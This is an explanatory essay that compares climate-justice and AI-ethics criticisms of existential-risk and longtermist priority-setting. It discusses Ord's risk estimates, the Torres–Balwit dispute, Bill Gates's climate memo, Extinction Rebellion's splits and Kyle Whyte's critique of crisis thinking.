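# Climate justice and AI ethics objections to existential-risk framing: how far the parallel holds

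## The two complaints and the ideas behind them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Since the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in 2002, a small research field has grown around it, and some wealthy donors use it to decide which dangers to work on first. Writers on climate justice and researchers in AI ethics both object to this way of setting priorities, and their objections sound much alike.

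On the climate side, Crary (2023) argues in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that theories of existential risk downgrade any hazard that would leave some humans alive. Crary writes that these theories treat climate change as such a hazard, while its harms fall "in dramatically lopsided fashion on racialised and Indigenous groups". On the AI side, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* to an open letter asking for a pause in AI training. They called longtermism, the philosophy they saw behind the letter, a dangerous ideology that "ignores the actual harms resulting from the deployment of AI systems today".

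The complaints run in opposite directions, though. Crary objects that climate change gets lower priority because it probably won't kill everyone, while Gebru and colleagues object that an imagined future AI gets priority over people whom existing AI already hurts. The two disputes have also overlapped. In May 2023, AI leaders declared that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (reported in Goudarzi, 2023). *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) pointed out that they had left out climate change.

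### Where the terms come from

Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* defines a risk as existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (as reproduced on the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page). A worldwide totalitarian state that lasted forever would meet the second condition even if nobody died. A war that killed half of humanity would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. Researchers in the field call that a global catastrophic risk, which *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* (McLaughlin 2024) describes as one that threatens a large share of the species but probably not all of it.

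Some writers use the term more narrowly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restricts it to extinction, because that is what people arguing about AI mostly have in mind. McLaughlin does the same for climate change and leaves open how bad extinction would be and why. Others also call a threat existential if it endangers the existence of a single person, community or nation. McLaughlin's example is settler colonialism, which was an existential threat to the indigenous cultures it reached. Many indigenous groups have already suffered the cultural devastation, displacement and mass death that people now fear for humanity as a whole, and this is one source of the resentment in the climate dispute.

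Longtermism is the view that making the far future go well is a key moral priority now. The philosopher William MacAskill coined the name in 2017, according to The Conversation. The view came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* page also describes strong longtermism, which holds that the far future is *the* key priority rather than *a* key priority. Longtermists care so much about extinction because it would prevent every later generation from existing. But worrying about extinction doesn't require longtermism. Anyone who thinks a disaster might kill everybody alive within a few decades has reason enough to want it prevented, even if longtermism is wrong.

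Climate justice is both a field of study and a campaign concerned with who causes climate change, who suffers from it and who owes what to whom. Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* (2021) traces one root to the United States in the early 1980s, when Black protesters fought the dumping of toxic chemicals in their communities. The campaign group CorpWatch used the phrase "climate justice" in a 1999 report on the fossil fuel industry and organised the first Climate Justice Summit a year later. A coalition that included CorpWatch issued the International Climate Justice Network's 27 *Bali Principles of Climate Justice* (2002), which it introduced by charging that the people hit hardest are the least responsible. According to Carbon Brief, high-income countries hold 14% of the world's population but account for 44% of the carbon dioxide emitted since pre-industrial times.

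Academic work on climate justice began with a concern for future people. The earliest scholarly use of the term that Carbon Brief reports is in a 1989 book on fairness between generations by the lawyer Edith Brown Weiss. The coalition also affirmed the right of unborn generations to a stable climate in the last of the Bali Principles. So climate justice writers and longtermists agree that future people count. They disagree about how far the number of future people should outweigh other concerns, and about whether anyone can discuss the future sensibly without discussing who did what in the past.

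AI ethics is the research and advocacy community that focuses on AI's present social harms and their unequal distribution. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) describes how it grew out of studies of systems already in use, such as face-analysis software whose error rates varied by race and sex, and a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra help. AI ethics has had two main conferences of its own since 2018, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026).

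The AI safety community focuses on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace its roots to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory and say that many of its present members joined to reduce existential risk. The community developed mostly outside universities, and its researchers still publish much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that safety researchers treat alignment, the task of getting AI systems to act as people want, as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

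Neither label is a good one. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses them only for convenience and notes that alignment researchers sometimes count as a third camp. Bristow and colleagues add that longtermism is itself an ethical position, and that discrimination by a police AI system is certainly a safety issue for the person it singles out.

### Four claims in one complaint

The complaint in both disputes contains at least four claims. The division is this reference's own, and the critics usually don't separate the claims. Gebru and colleagues make some version of all four in a statement of about a page.

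The *ranking claim* is that the existential-risk framing gives little weight to grave harms that do not threaten extinction. In the climate case, an essay in The Conversation objects that some longtermists see climate breakdown as "only a fairly minor issue" because they don't expect it to cause human extinction. In the AI case, Silva and Oduro object to an answer from Max Tegmark, a physicist and cofounder of the Future of Life Institute. When asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

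The *distribution claim* is that speaking of "humanity" as one victim hides who is harmed and who is responsible. Crary argues for a strong version, that someone who adds up wellbeing from no particular standpoint cannot recognise climate and other injustices at all, because recognising them requires knowing their history. For AI, Silva and Oduro sorted the papers from ten research conferences and found that none of the 2,182 on AI safety named Black communities in its title or abstract.

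The *displacement claim*, which AI writers often call the distraction argument, is that devoting attention, money or law to extinction leaves less for present harms. A climate essay published by Resilience (2022) says that longtermism "fatally distracts us" from the escalating damage to the climate. Gebru and colleagues, writing about AI, say it is "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of utopia or apocalypse.

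The *interests claim* is that the framing serves those who promote it. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, Émile Torres suggests that longtermism appeals to the rich because it excuses them from worrying much about global warming and poverty. In AI, a 2023 Nature editorial argued that talk of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

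### Why each claim needs its own test

A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the other three, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to another.

The ranking claim is mainly about values, since no measurement can settle how much weight to give a catastrophe that kills millions but spares the species. But it also depends on facts. Bristow and colleagues think the AI dispute stems partly from different estimates of how likely uncontrollable AI is. Safety researchers generally expect that such systems will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers have considered the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Two people with identical values would rank the dangers differently if one put the chance of disaster at one in ten and the other at one in a million, so what looks like callousness or short-sightedness may be a disagreement about odds.

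The distribution claim is about description, so it can be right even if preventing extinction deserves top priority. Someone who puts human survival first can still say who would die early in a catastrophe and who is profiting from the risk. Researchers can count how often anyone does, but the count needs interpreting, as Silva and Oduro's does. They had a language model classify papers by title and abstract, under a definition that puts most work on social bias in the ethics category, so the sorting itself explains some of the absence of race from the safety papers. They acknowledge this and add measures that do not depend on the sorting. Ethics papers seldom name Black communities either: 77 of 4,226 did, or 1.8%. At that rate, about 40 safety papers would have named them, but none did.

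Whether that is a fault depends on what a safety paper is for. About a third of safety papers study how models work internally, and it isn't obvious that such a paper ought to name any community. The omission is harder to excuse in a smaller group, the 91 papers that evaluate models for harmful or untrustworthy behaviour. The definition of that category expressly includes biased and unfair outputs, but Silva and Oduro found that race was not a central or substantial topic in any of the 91.

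The displacement claim is that present harms would have received more attention, money or legal protection if nobody had talked about extinction. This is a causal claim, so data can count for or against it. As Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument, talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer debate toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. These effects are then said to distract from present harms. On investment, Swoboda and colleagues reply that the success of ChatGPT explains both the flood of money and the rise in fear. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence that the fear drove the investment. They add that the extra money could pay for work on both present and future harms.

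Silva and Oduro's counts can be used to support either side. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers accepted at the ten conferences, which makes it look as if safety is taking over. But ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% over the same years and grew in number from 318 to 1,213, so the field doesn't appear to have been neglected. Perhaps it would have grown faster without competition from safety research. Conference papers are in any case a poor measure of budgets or legislators' time.

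The interests claim is about motives and benefits, which don't determine whether a warning is true. Klement (2002) explains why in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* A politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose the election may still be correct. Learning that a belief came from wishful thinking removes a reason to trust it but gives no reason to think it false, since a haphazard process is right about as often as it is wrong. To infer falsehood, a critic would have to show that the source is "anti-reliable", wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such sources are rare. So if a chief executive gains by saying that the company's product could end the world, listeners should discount the executive's word and look for evidence that doesn't depend on it. The same applies to the other side of the argument. Risto Uuk,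 one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so their reasoning should be checked closely but not rejected for that reason.

Even an academic who warns of extinction in good faith may help technology companies. According to Bristow and colleagues, talk of extinction brings these companies recruits, investors, publicity for how powerful their products are, and rules that burden smaller competitors. Some AI ethics researchers ask only that safety researchers admit their warnings may have these effects, whether or not the danger is real.

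### People on both sides, and on neither

In both pairs, the groups' positions overlap. The coalition behind the Bali Principles introduced them by saying that climate change may be "the biggest threat facing humanity", which treats humanity as a single victim, and many climate activists speak openly of extinction. MacAskill, as McLaughlin notes, acknowledges that warming will most harm those who did least to cause it. In AI, Bristow and colleagues find that both communities want stronger regulation and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article for Time, the AI safety researchers Brauner and Chan argued for attention to present harms as well.

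Open hostility is also rarer in research papers than on social media or in the press. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to sort about 3,500 AI ethics and AI safety papers by how they treat the other field, then checked by hand every paper it put in a less common category. They classed 95.4% as not engaging substantially with the dispute and only 32 papers as trying to discredit the other side. They think the silence is harmful too, because it leaves caricatures unchallenged, such as the idea that every safety researcher is a strong longtermist or that ethics researchers deny what AI can do.

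Many people with a stake in AI fit neither description. Bristow and colleagues mention security specialists, open-source developers, regulators, investors and the "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance faster. They also find people on the political left and right both among those who fear uncontrollable AI and among those who dismiss it. The two sides are even more separate in the climate case. McLaughlin observes that philosophers of climate justice and researchers on existential risk have mostly worked without reference to each other, so many of the people the dispute concerns have never taken part in it.

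## How longtermists rank climate change, and the objection to it

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of several dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put it at about 1 in 1,000 for climate change and about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't act as people want. Longtermists therefore tend to rank AI and engineered diseases above climate change, which critics such as Torres and Crary find appalling.

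### From the size of the future to a ranking

Longtermists start from the premise that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives. They add that future people could vastly outnumber present ones, and that more people make the world better, provided their lives go well. Some philosophers reject this last premise. Crary explains that they hold an "intuition of neutrality", according to which how well people's lives go matters morally but the number of people does not. Someone who holds this view can still want future people to live well, but won't count it as a loss if those people never exist.

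With all three premises in place, the rest is multiplication. Torres works an example in Current Affairs. Bostrom calculated that 10²³ people (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) could exist if humanity colonised the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own. Suppose you can either lift 1 billion people out of extreme poverty today or benefit 0.00000000001% of those future people. As a fraction, that percentage is 10⁻¹³, so the second option helps

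10²³ × 10⁻¹³ = 10¹⁰ people,

or 10 billion. That is ten times as many as the first option, and a longtermist who simply counts heads will choose it.

Torres's example assumes that the future people will exist and will benefit, but in practice anyone working to prevent extinction can only hope to change the odds a little. Longtermists account for this by using expected value, multiplying the size of a benefit by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a million lives then counts as much as saving one life for certain. Torres quotes a calculation of this kind in which MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves assume a much smaller future of 10¹⁴ lives. Reducing the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would be worth 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶, or a million lives. The argument therefore doesn't depend on people colonising a galaxy.

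This puts preventing extinction above almost everything else, but it doesn't say which cause of extinction to work on. For that, longtermists need odds. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a 2020 post on a forum for effective altruists, goes through Ord's figures, which include these:

| Source of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years | Ord's estimate |
| --- | --- |
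| Unaligned AI | about 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-caused dangers | about 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused dangers, such as permanent dystopia or nanotechnology | about 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |

Eliminating all existential risk from climate change would lower humanity's chance of catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points, as would cutting the risk from AI from 10% to 9.9%. The number of future people doesn't affect this comparison because it multiplies both sides equally. Each risk's priority depends on how likely it is and how easily people can change that likelihood.

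Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size wouldn't change the ranking. If AI is a third as dangerous as he thinks and climate change is three times as dangerous, AI is still about eleven times as dangerous as climate change. The forum post suggests, half jokingly, that the estimates might be off by a factor of ten to fifty. If the AI estimate were ten times too high and the climate estimate ten times too low, the risks would be equal. Errors that large are hard to rule out because there is no record of past extinctions to check either estimate against.

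### What Torres and Crary object to

Torres's essay begins with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given large sums to existential-risk research. In late 2020 Tallinn told CNBC that climate change "is not going to be an existential risk unless there's a runaway scenario". In a runaway scenario, warming feeds on itself until nothing can stop it, as probably happened on Venus. Tallinn was worried instead about AI, synthetic biology and "known unknowns", according to Proto Thema's *These are the 3 existential threats for humanity* (2021).

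Torres agrees that a runaway scenario is unlikely, but objects to what longtermists infer from the forecast. Greaves and MacAskill write that in evaluating actions one can often ignore, at first, the effects in the next hundred or even thousand years, and use them as little more than "tie-breakers". Torres expects the heatwaves, famines and displacement from climate change to occur within that period. If short-run effects only break ties, a disaster that kills a great many people but leaves civilisation able to recover will hardly ever affect a decision.

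*What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (Torres, 2022) returned to the subject after MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, in which his "best guess" is that agriculture would survive even fifteen degrees of warming. Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, told Torres that this was "complete nonsense". Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of civilisations at Cambridge, told Torres that even ten degrees would be "a mass extinction event in the long term". Both remarks appear in the blog post *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022). This criticism differs in kind from the first. If Lenton and Kemp are right, longtermists have the odds wrong and should rank climate change higher, which they can do without giving up any of their principles.

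Crary thinks the principles are the problem. She objects to asking whether global heating will cause extinction or will "only" kill billions, since the question makes the second answer sound like good news. She cites Ord's view that warming of thirteen degrees, though "a global calamity of an unprecedented scale", would fall short of an existential catastrophe. A longtermist can reply that the distinction is only a definition and implies nothing about how bad the calamity would be. That's fair, but Crary is objecting to how Ord and MacAskill also use the distinction to decide what is most urgent.

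Crary also argues that climate change should rank higher even if extinction is what matters most. Ord thinks environmental damage is less likely to cause extinction directly than to destabilise politics and so make other disasters more likely. She can't see why an indirect route should make the damage less urgent. Indirect risks are hard to count in a table with one row for each cause. If warming helps to start a nuclear war that ends civilisation, the table could record the catastrophe under nuclear war, and the figure for climate change would then understate how much existential risk we could avoid by limiting warming. Researchers on cascading climate risk study such chains.

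Crary's remaining complaint is about the remedies Ord and MacAskill discuss, which are clean energy, geoengineering and international schemes for cutting emissions. All of these leave the present economic order in place. MacAskill does write that solving climate change requires "companies like Shell to go out of business", but Crary dismisses this as empty rhetoric because his practical advice is to donate to effective charities. This complaint doesn't depend on how they rank climate change, since she could make it just as well against someone who ranked it first and wanted to solve it with carbon markets.

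### The 2022 floods in Pakistan

The 2022 monsoon floods in Pakistan, which left about a third of the country under water, make the distribution claim easier to assess. *Longtermists are an existential risk* reports more than 1,500 people dead, an estimated 33 million affected, some 1.8 million homes damaged or destroyed, and hundreds of thousands of livestock lost. Pakistan has nearly 3% of the world's people but produces about 1% of its greenhouse gas emissions. Warming wasn't the only cause of the floods, and working out its share is a separate problem.

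Someone who looks only at existential risk will give Pakistan's floods almost no weight, because they didn't change humanity's chance of surviving, and this is what the ranking claim objects to. Someone who instead counted every death and every lost home in full would reach the same total even if Pakistan had produced 30% of the world's emissions instead of 1%. To a climate justice writer the two cases are very different, because in the real one other countries did much of the damage and may owe Pakistan something for it. So giving more weight to present suffering would answer the ranking claim but not the distribution claim.

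MacAskill does notice who is responsible for climate change. In a passage quoted in Schliesser (2022), *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, he writes that warming of seven to ten degrees would do enormous harm to poor agrarian countries in the tropics, and he calls this "a colossal injustice" because these countries have contributed least to climate change. He then says it's hard to see how even this could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. Crary replies in a footnote that MacAskill treats the injustice as something that may happen one day and sets aside the question of what to do about it. The injustice plays no part in how he ranks climate change, though Crary's footnote doesn't show that he is indifferent to it.

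In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update, Ord says that existential risk from climate change has gone down, and his reasons show how far that risk can differ from the harm people actually suffer. The first is that the world is on course for lower emissions than the worst scenarios assumed, which is good for Pakistan too. The second is that the estimated range of warming has narrowed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, used to say that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably cause between 1.5°C and 4.5°C of warming, and it now says between 2.5°C and 4°C. This makes extreme warming less likely, which is what matters for existential risk, but it also makes the mildest outcomes less likely. Ord acknowledges this and says that he is leaving other ongoing harms aside.

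### What longtermists reply

Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran, accused Torres of selective quotation. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that priorities one to four should all be to reduce existential risk. The original sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and Bostrom isn't a utilitarian. Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres leaves out the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should regard both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad.

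Torres, in *A Harmful Idea*, responded by reproducing Balwit's whole text with comments between the paragraphs, and said that it "gets almost everything wrong". Balwit has a point about these two quotations, because the missing words change what Bostrom was endorsing. But they don't justify the ranking. Ord published his odds as his own opinion, and a critic can object to the order they produce without quoting Bostrom.

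Balwit also says that Torres confuses three questions: whether longtermists care about climate change, whether it could cause extinction or permanent collapse, and whether to call it an existential risk. Balwit says longtermists care a good deal about climate change and have helped raise millions for climate charities, and that calling one crime a murder and another a genocide doesn't mean being content with murder. Longtermists disagree about whether climate change could cause extinction or permanent collapse, and their answer determines whether they call it an existential risk. In a comment on Torres's 2022 article, a reader quotes John Halstead, who studied climate change for MacAskill's book. Halstead calls it "one of the most important problems in the world" but finds AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war more pressing because they get so little attention.

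This is a good answer to the charge of indifference but a weaker one to Crary, who is concerned with what people do. A donor who ranks climate change fifth and can fund only three causes will give it nothing, however important they think it is.

Haydn Belfield had already replied to an earlier short book by Torres. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that they don't apply to Ord. Bostrom's calculations multiply a tiny change in probability by an astronomical number of people, many of them simulated inside computers. Philosophers call this type of reasoning Pascal's mugging, and have long worried that it lets anyone who promises a large enough reward outweigh any sensible doubt. Ord doesn't need such reasoning, because he puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, and Belfield thinks good policy could cut existential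 risk by 1–10%. Ord's argument doesn't rely on simulated people, space settlement or total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing. He also appeals to duties to past generations and to the virtues of a civilisation that takes care of itself.

Belfield adds in passing that he disagrees with how Ord prioritises climate change, nuclear weapons and collapse, so a person can evidently accept longtermism and still dispute the ranking.

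### How much depends on the far future

If Ord's odds are right, the ranking may not depend on longtermism. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, about 8 billion people, a 1 in 10 chance of one amounts to 800 million expected deaths. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction from climate change amounts to 8 million, plus the people warming would kill without causing extinction. Someone who cares only about the present population would still put AI first, unless they expected climate change to kill hundreds of millions of people now living. The gap is wide, but this calculation overstates the case somewhat, because Ord's 1 in 10 also covers outcomes in which people survive under permanently bad conditions, and because deaths aren't the only harm.

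Suppose that Ord's odds are ten thousand times too high for both dangers, and the chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000 from AI and 1 in 10 million from climate change. The expected toll from AI among people now alive drops to 80,000. Ordinary climate harms could easily exceed that, so someone who counts only people now alive would put climate change first. Adding Greaves and MacAskill's 10¹⁴ future lives raises the expected loss to about a billion from AI and about 10 million from extinction through climate change, so AI ranks first again unless ordinary climate harms are enormous. Strong longtermism therefore makes little difference to someone who shares Ord's fears about AI, but it can determine which danger ranks first for someone who thinks extinction from either cause is very unlikely. Torres's examples, with their tiny fractions and enormous populations, are a fair criticism of the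 second person's reasoning but mostly don't apply to the first's.

Longtermists have another argument, which doesn't depend on the size of the future. Effective altruists compare causes by how important each is, how much progress is possible and how much money it already receives. Balwit wrote in 2021 that philanthropists were giving $5–9 billion a year to climate work, and governments and companies hundreds of billions, compared with roughly $200 million a year for all longtermist causes. If the first few million dollars spent on a problem do more good than the last few million, a donor might reasonably give the next dollar to AI while believing that the world should spend far more on climate change.

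The weakness of this argument is that it treats "climate" as one cause. A solar farm in China and a flood barrier in Sindh both count as climate spending, but plenty of money for the first doesn't mean there is enough for the second. Climate justice writers are often talking about the second. A donor who compared AI safety with flood protection in poor countries might still choose AI, but couldn't justify the choice by citing how much the world spends on clean energy.

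### Bill Gates's memo

In October 2025 Bill Gates ranked climate change below another cause without appealing to the far future. Gates (2025) addressed *Three tough truths about climate* to the delegates to COP30, that year's UN climate conference in Brazil. He told them that climate change is serious but "will not lead to humanity's demise", and that a "doomsday outlook" was drawing money away from better ways of helping people in a warming world. Gates turned his attention to vaccines and farming, whereas Tallinn, who had also denied that climate change was likely to end humanity, had turned to AI.

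His argument is about lives saved per dollar. Poverty-related health problems kill about 8 million people a year, he writes, while excessive heat kills around 500,000 and natural disasters directly kill 40,000 to 50,000. Prosperity also protects people from the weather. University of Chicago researchers found that projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half when the projection includes expected economic growth in poor countries. But rich countries are cutting aid. Gavi, the fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, will have 25% less to spend over the next five years than over the last five, though it has prevented 19 million deaths since 2000 at a little more than $1,000 each. Gates still wants emissions to reach zero and calls every tenth of a degree of avoided warming "hugely beneficial".

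Several climate scientists agreed with Gates that climate change won't wipe out humanity, but objected to how he used that point. In Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), the transcript of a panel held a week later, Katharine Hayhoe said she had never seen a scientific paper predicting that climate change would make humans extinct in this century or the next couple. Gates was therefore refuting a claim scientists don't make. Daniel Swain criticized a "false binary" which implies that anything short of the end of the world is manageable. Zeke Hausfather quoted a colleague, Kate Marvel, as saying "we can do a lot better than not extinct".

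They also doubted that climate work takes money from health. Gates's examples include a poor country that banned synthetic fertiliser to cut emissions, after which its harvests plummeted, and lenders who refuse to finance power plants that burn fossil fuels. These are real conflicts, but they don't show that money withheld from climate work would go to vaccines. Hausfather pointed out that most climate spending pays for clean energy in middle-income countries, and that a US government which cut its support for renewables wouldn't then send more aid abroad. He did allow, which is close to Gates's view, that in the poorest countries some of the money now spent on cutting emissions might do more good if it went to adaptation or to fighting disease.

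Hayhoe went further and said that the two problems can't be separated. She said Gates sees climate change as one more bucket to fill at the end of a row that includes poverty and disease, when it is really a hole in every bucket. Mann (2025) made a similar objection in Nature. Gates had told an interviewer that he would accept another 0.1 degree of warming in exchange for an end to malaria, and Mann replied that warming will make malaria worse. If so, Gates's comparison of deaths is misleading, because climate change would also be a cause of some of the deaths he attributes to disease. Even then, cutting emissions isn't necessarily the cheapest way to prevent those deaths, because lower emissions take decades to make much difference, while a bed net works this year.

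Not every climate specialist objected. Hulme, in *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’*, wrote that he fully agreed with Gates and had been making similar points for years. Hayhoe herself told Axios' *How Bill Gates is reframing the climate change debate* (2025) that the content was "mostly really great" but that she would have framed it very differently. According to Media Matters' *Tell The News to Cover Climate Change*, Donald Trump announced that he had won the war on the climate change "hoax" because Gates had admitted to being wrong. Gates called this a "gigantic misreading" of the memo.

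Gates doesn't propose sacrificing people alive today for future generations, and he says repeatedly that the poor will suffer most from warming. But his proposal would leave many climate justice writers dissatisfied. He divides emissions by economic sector, such as electricity or manufacturing, and asks how to get the most from each dollar of aid. By that test, Pakistan should receive money if a dollar does more good there than elsewhere, regardless of whether the countries paying had helped to cause its floods.

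## Extinction warnings inside the climate movement

Gates thinks a "doomsday outlook" leads people to neglect the poor. A few activists who hold that outlook have said openly that justice must wait. Their reason is the reverse of the longtermists'. They argue that climate change might kill everyone, so nothing else can come first. In 2020 Jonathan Logan, an American organiser, said, "We don't have time to argue about social justice." Kyle Whyte, a philosopher at the University of Michigan and a member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, quotes the sentence in *Against Crisis Epistemology* (2020) as an example of an attitude that people in some places express daily. He attributes the remark to Extinction Rebellion (XR), a protest movement that began in Britain in 2018 and became known for blocking roads and bridges and inviting arrest.

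### Where the remark came from

Logan made the remark as a founder of XR America, a breakaway group, and wasn't speaking for that movement. It appeared in Vice's *A Debate Over Racism Has Split One of the World's Most Famous Climate Groups*, which Vice later corrected to say that his chapter had no affiliation with XR US, the national body.

The split was over one demand. American members had voted to add to the movement's British programme a call for reparations for environmental injustice and, in Extinction Rebellion US's wording, "a just transition that prioritizes the most vulnerable people and indigenous sovereignty". Extinction Rebellion America wrote a replacement. Its Chicago chapter's page, *Extinction Rebellion Bald Eagles*, gives the fourth demand as "One people, one planet, one future" and calls for planetary repair "on the basis of equity and mutual survival interest". The new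 text keeps the word "equity" but doesn't name anyone who has suffered more than others or anyone who should pay. This is a very clear example of the kind of omission the distribution claim is about.

Just before the sentence that Whyte quotes, Logan said that if we don't solve climate change, "Black lives don't matter", and neither does the #MeToo movement. He presumably meant that no cause can succeed on a ruined planet, much as Tegmark said that other worries about AI stop mattering once everyone is extinct. He also had a tactical reason. XR believes it must mobilise 3.5% of the population to force radical change, and Logan wanted the movement to have room for a born-again wheat farmer in Nebraska who supports Trump but fears for his grandchildren. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the British movement, similarly told a podcast that "everyone's gonna die in the next 30 years" and that identity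 politics can't appeal to everyone. Hayhoe, however, has never seen a scientific paper predicting human extinction this century.

The polling that Vice cites makes the tactical argument look weak. In a Yale survey, 7% of Republicans said they would consider joining non-violent civil disobedience over climate change, while about 30% of Democrats might be open to it. In another, 69% of Hispanic and 57% of African American respondents were alarmed or concerned about rising temperatures, compared with 49% of white respondents. These surveys suggest that Logan was prepared to put off likely supporters to court unlikely ones, though they don't show that a demand for justice wins recruits. Cherri Foytlin, a Diné and Latina activist who had fought an oil pipeline in Louisiana, said she joined XR US only because of the fourth demand.

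XR US had already disowned the new group in an email of 17 April, *XR US National Team's Statement on XR America* (2020), which called it a "non-affiliated splinter group" and accused it of "an ongoing campaign to undermine climate justice movements". Vice's article quotes these phrases, so the email was a reply to XR America's position, not to Logan's sentence.

The British movement had a similar argument in May 2019, when Common Dreams (2019) published an open letter to XR from Wretched of the Earth and dozens of allied groups. XR had warned that the future of the species was bleak, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg had told world leaders that "our house is on fire". The groups replied that for indigenous, Black and working-class people, among others, "the house has been on fire for a long time". They still welcomed XR and called getting arrested a valid tactic, provided that those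 able to take the risk also spoke up about racist policing. That October, XR members writing in Common Dreams asked the movement to acknowledge more publicly the role of colonialism and capitalism in causing the crisis.

In July 2020 Extinction Rebellion (2020) apologised, conceding that relying on arrest had "made it easier for people of privilege to participate" and promising to put anti-racism first. The apology is about policing and doesn't discuss whether talk of extinction had also put people off. Interviews for *Beyond Inclusion?* with 40 ethnic-minority and working-class people in England and Wales suggest that it may have. Interviewees were very worried about the climate, but XR's "discourse and activities, overall" tended to alienate them. Forty interviews can't show how common this reaction was, or how much of it was due to the message rather than the tactics.

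### How a crisis can excuse harm

Logan's remark is only one illustration of Whyte's argument. Whyte writes that colonisers often defend their actions as a response to a crisis, and that the crisis may be real. By the nineteenth century, intensive farming had damaged soils in parts of Europe and North America, and guano, the droppings of seabirds, was a good fertiliser. In 1856 the United States passed a law letting Americans seize any guano island that no other government controlled. In South America, imperial powers forced Chinese labourers to dig guano under appalling conditions.

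An epistemology is an account of how people know things. Whyte uses "epistemology of crisis" to mean a way of seeing the world in which the present always seems new. In this view, something terrible and unlike anything before is about to happen, so people must find a new kind of solution at once. Whyte examines two of the view's presumptions, that the crisis is unprecedented and that it is urgent.

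Calling a crisis unprecedented implies that the past has few useful lessons for it. Whyte's example is the resettlement of indigenous communities from eroding coasts in the Arctic, the Pacific Northwest and the Gulf of Mexico. The United States has been moving indigenous peoples since at least the nineteenth century, to Oklahoma, to shrinking reservations and later to big cities, yet journalists, scientists and politicians describe the coastal resettlements as the first time it has had to do such a thing. People who believe this won't ask what went wrong before or consult those who remember. They are likely to repeat old wrongs, such as leaving the community with no say in where it goes, while sincerely believing they are helping.

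The philosopher Dale Jamieson has called climate change an "unprecedented problem" and blamed it on greed, dishonesty and short-sightedness. Whyte answers in a 2019 essay on the blog Biopolitical Philosophy that this list sounds a lot like settler colonialism. Both can be right, because the change in the atmosphere may be new in human history even though governments have long driven people off their land.

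Urgency does damage in a different way, by leading people to see some of the harm they cause as unfortunate but acceptable and to put off questions of justice. In the 1950s the United States opened a dam at The Dalles in Oregon that drowned Celilo Falls, a major indigenous fishery. Politicians justified such sacrifices by citing the needs of the Cold War. One senator offered "our Indian friends" a salute of appreciation for their "great donation", which he described as "surrender of the only way of life which some of them knew". He understood the loss, but the supposed emergency allowed him to describe it as a gift when the government had imposed it.

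Whyte's main climate example is Mount Elgon in Uganda. In the 1990s a Dutch foundation and the Uganda Wildlife Authority planted eucalyptus trees in the national park there to offset emissions from power companies in the Netherlands. Whyte quotes a 2008 account by Victoria Tauli-Corpuz and Aqqaluk Lynge. They write that the authority violently drove out the Benet, the mountain's indigenous people, after Mount Elgon became a national park in 1993. The Benet moved to caves and to mosques in neighbouring villages. Park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004. The Benet also lost their crops and grazing land, although the project's coordinators claimed that the project had improved local lives.

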